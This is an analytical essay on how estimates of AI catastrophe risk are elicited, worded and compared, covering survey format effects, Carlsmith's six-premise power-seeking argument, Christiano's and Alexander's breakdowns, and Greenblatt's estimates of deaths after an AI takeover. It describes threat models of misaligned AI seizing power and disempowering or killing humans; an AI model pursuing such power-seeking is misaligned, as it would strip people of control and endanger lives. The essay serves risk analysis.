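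Odds are also easy to misread. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people sometimes compare only the denominators and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made that mistake would have written a larger X to express more worry. Ferrell and Johnson also found several kinds of bias in five experiments where people converted proportions below 1% between relative frequencies, decimals and displays of dots.

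Finally, many respondents may have had no number in mind until the survey asked for one. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. If so, these respondents had no settled belief for either format to distort.

Another commenter on the announcement proposed an experiment that could separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and the other would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on 5. The examples would be the main cause if the first group gave the tiny answers, and the format would be if the second group did.

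### Whether researchers who write 5% mean it

The graduates' 5% happens to equal the usual median among AI researchers. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the researchers' figure would collapse in the same way.

Her first argument is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation. But the graduates did answer 5%, and the answer changed when the question asked for odds. Perhaps some people write 5% by convention to mean "unlikely".

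Grace wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but she notes that this would make almost no difference to the results. More than half of the researchers gave at least 5% on the 2023 impact question, so the median would still be 5% even if everyone else had meant zero.

She also asks whether 10% stands for less than 2% if 5% stands for something below 1%, and what 50% would then mean. Over a third of the researchers answered at least 10% on every version of the question, and they can hardly all have been trying to write a minuscule number, so a simple error of notation is unlikely. This is less reassuring if people have no stable number in mind, because the 10% answers might also fall if the question mentioned lightning.

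Grace adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that it was extreme and surprising. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' 3% estimate by a factor of 10,000, it would be about 1 in 330,000, close to the chance of dying from lightning.

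Grace argues that the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable even if the effect turned out to be common. The comparison with asteroids supports her argument.

Her last argument is that if thinking harder exposed 5% as a mistake, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give much lower numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. However, people who consider AI dangerous are more likely to think about it a lot in the first place. They may also have spent that time without ever comparing AI's risks with other improbable events.

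Superforecasters are probably a better test, because they have more practice with probabilities. Their median for extinction by AI by 2100, 0.38%, was about a fifth of the graduates' answer in percentages and over 100,000 times their answer in odds. That favors Grace's side, though not decisively, since superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions where the probabilities weren't tiny. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a median of a few percent from people new to the subject, but a much weaker reason to distrust one from researchers.

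### Better ways to ask

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

This matters for policy as well as surveys. Morris describes an argument from some advocates of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should be especially careful where the dangers are uncertain. They say that if forecasters can't reliably distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller estimate of a catastrophe as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, thought people are more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%. If Pinsent is right, treating the smaller figure as the larger would usually exaggerate the danger.

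The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can judge tiny probabilities in simulated worlds, where researchers know the right answer. It was also considering comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested first asking for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, say, or between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrowing it down. He also proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise.

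*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a statistic in more than one format, and a survey could do the same with respondents' answers. Someone who typed 5% would see 1 in 20, and someone who typed 1 in 15 million would see 0.0000067%. If people kept their answers after seeing both versions, those answers would be better evidence of real beliefs.

### Format effects on AI timelines

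AI researchers' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive also depend on the format. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities version, people said how many years it would take for HLMI to become, for example, 50% likely. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would exist by certain dates. Both kinds of answer describe how the probability of HLMI rises over time, so a consistent person's answers would agree. But the forecasts put HLMI at 50% likely after 17 years in the first version and after 34 in the second.

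A factor of two is small beside 750,000, but it can carry over into an estimate of doom with a deadline. Suppose HLMI is equally likely to arrive in each year that begins without it. Its chance of arriving within ten years is then:

- Fixed probabilities: 1 − 0.5^(10/17) ≈ 33%
- Fixed years: 1 − 0.5^(10/34) ≈ 18%

If HLMI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, the ten-year risk would be 6.7% based on the first figure and 3.7% based on the second.

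A change of wording had a bigger effect than the change of format. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outdo human workers at every task, which is how HLMI is defined, and others when machines would outdo them at every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but respondents put it about 70 years later. Some may have thought that a job also involves trust or responsibility, which a list of tasks leaves out. But Grace and colleagues told them to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, so this explains only part of the gap.

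### When a percentage is not a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misreported some answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts. The panel's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

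The experts had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. That November, readers pointed out that a scenario can be the best match of three without being accurate and, more seriously, that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should someone who thinks 30% is only the most likely share.

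Even if experts averaged over the possible futures, their answers needn't equal their probabilities. With R for rapid progress, the expected share is:

P(R) × (share choosing "rapid" if R) + P(not R) × (share choosing "rapid" if not R)

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 70% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then expect 25% of panelists to choose "rapid" (7% + 18%), which is two and a half times the probability the expert gave it. The share and the probability are guaranteed to match only if every panelist would choose "rapid" if it happens and none would if it doesn't.

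A co-author of the report initially defended presenting the results as probabilities, and explained that asking about other panelists made it possible to reward good forecasts. By early December the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

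## The 2021 survey on lost future value

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked people working on long-term AI risk about a future far less valuable than it might have been, which would be much harder to observe than human extinction.

Both of his questions began "How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future" and continued "will be drastically less than it could have been, as a result of". They ended with different causes:

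- Question 1: "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
- Question 2: "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

Neither question set a deadline or assumed that anyone would build advanced AI. Bensinger titled the survey "Existential risk from AI" and modeled the wording on Bostrom's definition, which includes permanent losses short of extinction.

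In question 1, a note defined the baseline for comparison as an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on technical safety, rather than a perfect outcome. For example, that world might have 10,000 top researchers work on technical safety for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. Question 2 had no such note, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare.

### Who answered, and what they said

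Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared the survey at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The median answer was 20% for question 1 and 30% for question 2, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to question 2 varied greatly by employer:

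| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |

Only five people said they worked at MIRI, and nobody said they worked at DeepMind. Without the MIRI respondents, the overall mean would be about 35%, so they account for some of the high average but not most of it. Some of the 17 people who gave no employer may also have worked at MIRI.

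People who knew the field well misjudged their colleagues' views. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organizations would give a claim similar to question 1 more than a 10% chance. In the survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organizations (58%) gave question 1 more than a 10% chance. Before publishing the results, he invited readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*. Five of the six readers who posted a guess for the median on question 1 guessed too low.

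A similar survey a few months earlier had produced much lower numbers. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers about existential catastrophe due to AI (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The 75 who replied gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. This question also covered deliberate misuse, so its answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's question 2, but the median was only a third as high.

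The groups differed, since only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI. Bensinger also let people write any number, while the earlier survey offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Clarke suspected that "drastically less than it could have been" also sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases should mean roughly the same thing. Neither survey randomly assigned people to different wordings, so the results can't show how much each difference contributed.

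### Complaints about the wording

One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" confusing because it could describe either a world that AI had destroyed or a future far better than the present but still drastically worse than it could have been. This person would have given a lower number for the first meaning and a higher one for the second, and tried to choose a number in between.

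Another respondent answered 50% to question 2 but thought 15% fit the most plausible narrow reading. A nearly ideal future might require advanced AI that does what people want, so on a broad reading, a world that never builds such AI counts as a failure even if nothing goes wrong in it. A third respondent pointed out that the people deploying AI may have bad intentions, in which case the future could be better if their systems disobeyed. This person answered 56% but would have given 38% for the question taken literally.

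One respondent gave very different answers to the two questions, 20% and 90%. They thought that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient, and that even a huge research effort would leave most of the danger in place.

After Bensinger published the results, readers argued about how much loss counted as "drastic". One asked whether a future 99.9% as good as the best possible one would count, since the missing 0.1% might still be enormous in absolute terms. Bensinger replied that he had meant a large *relative* loss. He thought that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. Other readers had assumed a much higher threshold. They cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that after an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

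Bensinger had left the threshold vague on purpose. He expected failures of advanced AI to destroy at least 98% of the future's value in almost every case, so it would hardly matter whether the threshold was 50% or 80%. But respondents who expected milder failures had to decide for themselves how much loss counted. Paul Christiano similarly gave an estimate for an irreversibly worse future without specifying how much worse. The reader who had asked about 99.9% suggested asking instead what fraction of the future's value people expected humanity to lose.

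### Expected fraction of value lost

To calculate this fraction, a person divides the future into outcomes of which exactly one will happen. Each outcome gets a probability p and a share L, the part of the future's possible value that it loses. The expected fraction of value lost is then:

Σ p × L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

L is 0 for the best future that people could realistically reach and 1 for a future with no value. It can exceed 1 if the future contains so much suffering that it is worse than nothing. A p(doom), by contrast, is the total probability of all outcomes worse than some threshold, regardless of how much worse they are.

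Suppose two researchers, Marta and Felix, both report a p(doom) of 20%. Marta thinks a catastrophe would destroy 98% of the future's value, and that without one everything will go as well as it can. Felix thinks a catastrophe would destroy half of the value, and that humanity will waste a tenth of it even without one.

| | Loss in a catastrophe (20% likely) | Loss otherwise (80% likely) | Expected fraction lost |
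|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 98% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Felix | 50% | 10% | 10% + 8% = 18% |

Their totals are almost the same, but they would disagree about how much preventing a catastrophe is worth. If every catastrophe could be replaced with an ordinary future, Marta's expected loss would fall by 19.6 percentage points, to zero. Felix's would fall by only 8 points, to 10%. If Felix instead thought humanity would waste 30% of the value in ordinary futures, his expected loss would be 34%, with his p(doom) still at 20%.

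The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a more extreme example, with numbers he describes as close to his own views. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. By "best feasible" he means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The expected value is 80% of 10%, or 8% of the best feasible value, so the expected fraction lost is 92%.

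Someone with these beliefs could report a p(doom) of 20%. Removing that risk would raise the expected value by only two percentage points, from 8% to 10%. Making the surviving futures as good as possible, without reducing the risk, would raise it by 72 points. MacAskill infers that the second problem is 36 times as large, though he thinks it may also be harder to make progress on.

MacAskill's 20% covers only near-worthless futures, which *Supplement* (2026) defines as those whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that left 1% of the best future's value would therefore count as survival, although Bensinger would call it an existential catastrophe. The expected fraction of value lost doesn't depend on where this threshold is set, because the takeover adds its probability times 99% either way.

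### When one probability is enough

If nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to ideal, the probability of catastrophe and the expected fraction lost would be almost equal. Bensinger's defense of his vague threshold relies on a similar assumption about AI failures. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into two distinct groups, very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two.

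*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that they probably do vary. A dictator who ruled forever could make the world terrible, wonderful or anything in between, and different groups could divide the universe's resources and use them well or badly. The paper also describes a case in which the better choice depends on which measure is used. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would entrench authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. The expected loss, measured against a surviving world without that government, would therefore rise from 1% to 5%.

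In the comment *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill separates how long civilization lasts from how good it is on average. He thinks its duration could be nearly all-or-nothing, because humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or survive for billions, but its average quality could be anywhere between the best and the worst possible. So a threshold such as "drastic" discards little information about duration but a lot about quality.

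A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post that criticizes the rule of simply minimizing existential risk, defended the threshold. The commenter argued that most events with lasting bad effects would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. That would preserve the concept of existential catastrophe, but someone with MacAskill's views might then have to report its probability as far above 20%.

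### Keeping one star

The choice of L matters most if AI systems take nearly all of the reachable universe and leave humans the Solar System. People in online forums have argued at length over whether this would be a catastrophe.

Those who count keeping only one star as a catastrophe point out that humanity could reach about four billion galaxies and knows of no other intelligent life that might claim them. Humanity would therefore lose almost all of what it could have had. They add that the loss is avoidable, because people could prepare much more carefully before building superintelligence.

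Their opponents reply that most people judge the future by comparing it with the present, and nobody today relies on having other galaxies. When people call a war "existential" for a country, they mean that it could destroy the country, not that it could limit its growth. One participant noted that a future with only 1% of humanity's potential could still be unbelievably good, and so reserved "drastic" for losses above roughly 99.999%.

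Other participants thought the answer depends on what the AI systems do with the rest of the universe. Since Bostrom's "humanity" can include machines, the AI systems might fulfill its potential themselves. One participant argued that AI systems that spare humans must share some of our values and would probably do broadly good things elsewhere. But they might spare humans only because doing so takes few resources. If the other galaxies ended up full of paperclips, most people who accept an outcome where humans keep only the Solar System might change their minds.

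A skeptic dismissed the scenario as too unlikely to matter, because an AI that seized the universe but respected human boundaries would be "threading an incredibly fine needle". The reply was that a word's meaning shouldn't depend on one person's forecast, because people with different forecasts need to use it with each other. This is a good reason to specify which outcome is meant, but it doesn't favor either definition of doom.

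In another discussion, a commenter put the chance of extinction at only 20–40% but had "very high doom expectations" in the sense of losing cosmic wealth. The other participant used "doom" to mean a universe full of AI without moral worth. This participant cared about their own survival, that of their friends and family, and distant successors who would share some human values, and considered the case of an untouched Earth hair-splitting.

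If these two people agreed on the probability of every outcome, their estimates under the formula could differ only because of L. Suppose they both assign 30% to extinction, 60% to humans keeping only the Solar System and 10% to an ideal future. If value is proportional to the resources that people put to good use, and the AI systems waste the rest, L is almost exactly 1 for the Solar System outcome and the expected loss is about 90%. If a flourishing Solar System provides 90% of the value of an ideal future, L is 0.1 and the expected loss is 36%.

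### Whose ethics sets the share

One objection is that no measurement could settle which of these two values of L is right. A small civilization loses nearly all future value if each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, but it may already be close to the maximum if value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people. Few of us would give up a guarantee of that world for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that value has an upper limit on the common-sense view.

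Even the value of L for extinction is controversial. Greaves notes that extinction may be less bad on "person-affecting" theories than on theories that add up everyone's welfare. On person-affecting theories, roughly, how good or bad an outcome is depends on how it affects particular people. On theories that give great weight to suffering, or to the harm humans do to animals, extinction might even be an improvement.

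One reply is that deciding what counts as doom already requires ethical judgments. Someone who says the Solar System outcome is not doom has judged it good enough, and Bensinger's respondents had to make similar judgments before giving a percentage. The philosophers Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. Greaves was not convinced that it would help people with different values. They would either agree on which events count but not on how bad those events are, or agree on how bad a catastrophe is but not on which events count. She thinks neither is clearly better for discussion.

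The reply works well for "existential catastrophe" but less well for extinction, because two people with opposite ethical views can mean the same thing by the probability that all humans die. Judging that an outcome is beyond some threshold is also easier than judging whether it loses 60% or 95% of the future's value. Giving the probability of each outcome separately from the share of value it loses avoids part of the problem, because readers with other values can substitute their own shares.

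A large expected loss can also make the future sound bleaker than it is. Moorhouse, who wrote parts of *Better Futures* with MacAskill, warns in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value may sound barren or hollow. But today's world might also achieve only a tiny fraction, even if all its harm and pain were removed. So MacAskill's 92% is compatible with an 80% chance of a future much better than the present.

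## Researchers who split their estimates by outcome and by cause

Some researchers publish a separate probability for each outcome instead of a single p(doom). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in a 2023 post after people misread numbers he had given on a podcast. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, for example, put a 50% chance of doom in its headline, although Christiano had put the chance of AI takeover at 10–20% in the same interview.

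### Christiano's overlapping totals

In the post, Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, by which he meant a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. The 22% combines a 15% chance that systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that eventually do.

He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI at 20%, where "powerful" means able to make human labor obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up" its future within the same ten years. The three figures overlap, and the post gives enough detail to separate them:

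| What goes wrong | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism or similar | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other permanent damage | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

"Other permanent damage" includes people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Causes other than takeover account for 9 of the 20 percentage points for mass death and 24 of the 46 for a ruined future. Someone who took the 46% as the chance of AI takeover would overstate Christiano's estimate, which is 22%, by a factor of about two.

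The table also suggests that half of all takeovers would leave most people alive through the first ten years. A reader noticed that the 11% leaves out later deaths, so the chance that a takeover eventually kills most people could be higher than half.

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. When a reader asked, Christiano said by "most" he meant more than half of humanity. For the 46% total, he had assumed that non-takeover disasters killing most people were about as likely as extinction, and he wasn't sure how accurate that assumption was.

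The figures have no calendar deadline either, because the ten years start when someone builds powerful AI. If that happened in 2045, the period would run until 2055, so the 20% isn't comparable with a forecast for 2050.

Christiano's post also shows how much an estimate depends on which causes count. He thought that AI would speed up technological change so much that something else might kill people soon afterwards, and he wouldn't call such deaths "from AI". One reader, who put existential risk related to AI at 80–90%, had believed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. The apparent gap between them shrank from about 65 points to about 40 once both counted the same causes.

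Christiano's estimates account for the preventive efforts he expected. With no effort to avoid takeover, he would have put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50% instead of 15%. He doubted that "no effort" was a clear enough condition, since a company that fixes its product to please customers is already making some effort.

Christiano warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. A reader responded with a breakdown that allowed for such uncertainty: 24% for takeover, 7% for catastrophic misuse, 36% for a good outcome, and 33% for futures that fit none of these categories. Takeover and misuse together gave the reader a p(doom) of 31%, but counting half of the unclassified futures as bad would raise it to nearly 48%.

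### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered a single cause of catastrophe and broke it into steps. The worry is that AI systems will try to gain power over people because it helps them reach their goals. The report concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

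His argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
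| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is therefore about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises is enough to more than double it, to 12%. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not revise the individual premises.

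People can put different numbers on the same premises, which makes it easier to find where they disagree. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own values without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has settled the first premise can set it to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's estimate to 7.9% if his other numbers stay the same.

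Critics often say that long arguments of this kind push estimates down. People hesitate to give any premise more than 90%, and six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%. Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%, but he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related objection, that Carlsmith lists the conditions for catastrophe when he could have listed the conditions for safety. If a safe future needs four things to go right and each has an 85% chance, the chance of safety is only 52%. Which structure is better depends on whether catastrophe requires all six of Carlsmith's steps. He says it doesn't always, since someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, and he would add a percentage point or two to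 his estimate for such cases.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". But 35 of those 95 percentage points come from the deadline, because they cover futures in which APS systems cannot be built by 2070.

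The 95% also includes many disasters. In a footnote, Carlsmith excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and ones in which AI goes wrong without seeking power. This rules out a dictator with obedient AI or a war fought with AI-designed weapons, as long as the systems did what their owners wanted. A gradual loss of human influence counts only if power-seeking systems cause it. Many such systems could satisfy premise 5 by together disempowering humanity over decades, but the argument does not cover people handing over one decision after another to systems that never sought power.

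Carlsmith estimates the probability of disempowerment, so like Christiano, he gives no probability of extinction. He counts only unintentional losses of human power, because he thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right choice.

The closest match to Carlsmith's outcome and cause is Christiano's 22% for takeover, which assumes that powerful AI exists. Carlsmith's estimate on a similar assumption is the 7.9% above, so Christiano's is about three times as high. Comparing Christiano's 46% with Carlsmith's 5% would exaggerate the difference to a factor of nine. Even the closer comparison is rough, because APS systems, unlike the AI in Christiano's estimate, need not be able to replace all human labor.

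### The researchers who were asked about causes

In their 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, Clarke and colleagues asked which causes were most likely. Respondents were to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

- **Superintelligence:** A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
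- **Influence-seeking:** Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans end up extinct or without any influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- **War:** Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have occurred without developments in AI.
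- **Misuse:** Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

Christiano had described the second and third scenarios in an earlier essay. An example of the third is a system that is told to lower the crime rate and makes crimes harder to report.

No scenario stood out. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The means were 15–18% for the five and 25% for "other". But respondents disagreed strongly. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The language models surveyed in 2026 gave much more uniform answers, mostly loss of control.

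The first three scenarios all involve AI systems that don't do what people want, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. The median probability of the catastrophe itself was 10%, so a rough estimate for misaligned AI alone is half of that, or 5%. This happens to equal Carlsmith's original figure but, unlike his, has no deadline.

Clarke and colleagues never published their full results, but Scott Alexander saw them and described them in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to failures of the technology. Alexander estimated the difference as roughly 10% versus 15% per scenario. The groups may differ because people know most about the dangers in their own field, or because their work brings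 those dangers to mind more easily.

Alexander also changed the question in his conclusions. He wrote that people in the field mostly assign about 10% to "unaligned AI" causing "human extinction". The 10% also covered war and misuse, as well as catastrophes that leave survivors, so the respondents' probability for what he described must have been well below 10%.

### Rival rules for which causes count

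The narrowest common definition of "doom" counts only catastrophes caused by AI systems acting against human wishes. Carlsmith's is narrower because the systems must also seek power. A broader definition adds deliberate misuse. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses "doom" in this broader sense, for dangers ranging from bad actors weaponizing AI to systems slipping out of control.

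Some researchers would also count AI that makes other disasters more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should cover systems much weaker than human-level AI, including those that already existed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, which build up from many smaller harms.

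Clarke and colleagues used the broadest rule, counting any existential catastrophe that people could have prevented by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The survey team replied that they had intended to include such cases and should have said so. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader objected that the rule combines the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, although the two call for opposite policies.

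The 2023 project with skeptical and concerned forecasters counted only catastrophes that would not have happened without recent advances in AI, so the war in 2050 would not count.

| Rule | AI systems seize power | Terrorists succeed only with AI's help | States go to war over AI | A war that better AI would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misaligned AI or deliberate misuse | Yes | Yes | No | No |
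| Would not have happened without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better choices about AI could have avoided it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One person's probability for each row must be at least as high as for the row above it. Groups of respondents don't always follow this rule. In the AI Impacts surveys, answers were higher when the question used the narrower "inability to control" wording than when it covered AI advances in general.

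Even a clear rule can give odd results when a catastrophe has several causes. A nuclear war that an AI system started could count twice, as in the 2022 tournament. Some catastrophes can also go uncounted. Suppose an engineered pathogen and a nuclear war strike in the same month, either would have been enough to kill everyone, and only the pathogen depended on AI. The extinction would have happened without AI, so it does not count as caused by AI. The probabilities for separate causes can therefore add up to more or less than the total risk.

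One alternative is to count only the risk that AI adds. If the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war this century is 4% without AI and 6% with it, AI adds 2 percentage points. Someone who counts every such war in which AI plays a part might attribute all 6 points to AI. The added risk could be negative if AI prevented more wars than it caused.

In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington presents an online tool from 2026, a tree in which users enter probabilities for different routes to catastrophe. According to the follow-up post, *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, the branches are mutually exclusive, so no route is counted twice. The first split separates worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. The tool then multiplies the user's probability of being in each kind of world by the risk in that world.

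If someone is 90% sure that AI raises the risk of nuclear war from 4% to 6%, the tree puts 90% of 6%, or 5.4%, on the AI side. The risk that AI adds is only 1.8 points, which is 90% of the 2-point increase. Herrington acknowledges in a footnote that "AI-caused" is hard to define and that the team argued about it repeatedly.

The tool is more useful for finding disagreements. In one example, a user raises the risk in worlds with several powerful AI systems from 10% to 15%. The total rises by only 2.2 points because this user gives such worlds a 44% chance. Building the tree also led the team to take more seriously the possibility that well-meaning AI systems cause a disaster by mistake. Some readers thought the tree left out more important questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether governments will act. The tool also comes with ready-made estimates for famous people, which an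 AI system generated from their public statements. Herrington notes that those people have not endorsed the estimates, but someone could easily include them in a list of real ones.

### Alexander's estimate from 2026

Alexander published his own figures in June 2026, after someone had misinterpreted his beliefs. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) starts from a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a further 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The combined probability is:

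20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%

Alexander's total of 44% is close to Christiano's 46%, but they divide it differently. Alexander gives 20% to AI systems that want everyone dead and could kill everyone, while Christiano gives 11% to takeovers that kill most people within ten years. Alexander's other 24 points cover partly misaligned AI, regimes with abhorrent values, bioweapons and nuclear war. He doesn't divide them further, so his total chance of extinction could be anywhere between 20% and 44%.

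His total also depends on what he counts as a bad outcome. He thinks most coups carried out with AI would probably turn out fine, because a dictator with a completely secure position and unlimited wealth would have little reason to be cruel. A reader who considers any permanent dictatorship a catastrophe would have to raise the 30%.

The 20% accounts for companies' current safety work. If companies did only what normal corporate incentives encourage, Alexander would raise it to 50%, and the total would be 65% if the 30% stayed the same.

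### From takeover to deaths

Christiano, Carlsmith and Alexander leave open how likely it is that a takeover would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt addressed that question in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

The largest part of this comes from industrial expansion. AI systems that didn't care about people might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources these systems could eventually use, so even a very slight wish to spare people might be enough. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight reason to spare people, and a 20% chance that this reason wouldn't be enough, for example because rival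 systems were racing each other. That leaves people safe from industrial expansion in about 68% of takeovers (85% × 80%). After some adjustments, he puts extinction from this cause at 15%. He adds about 5% for killing during the struggle for power and 4% for AI systems that actively want people dead.

To get the expected share of deaths, he combines the 25% chance of extinction with the futures that have survivors, in which about 35% of people die:

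25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

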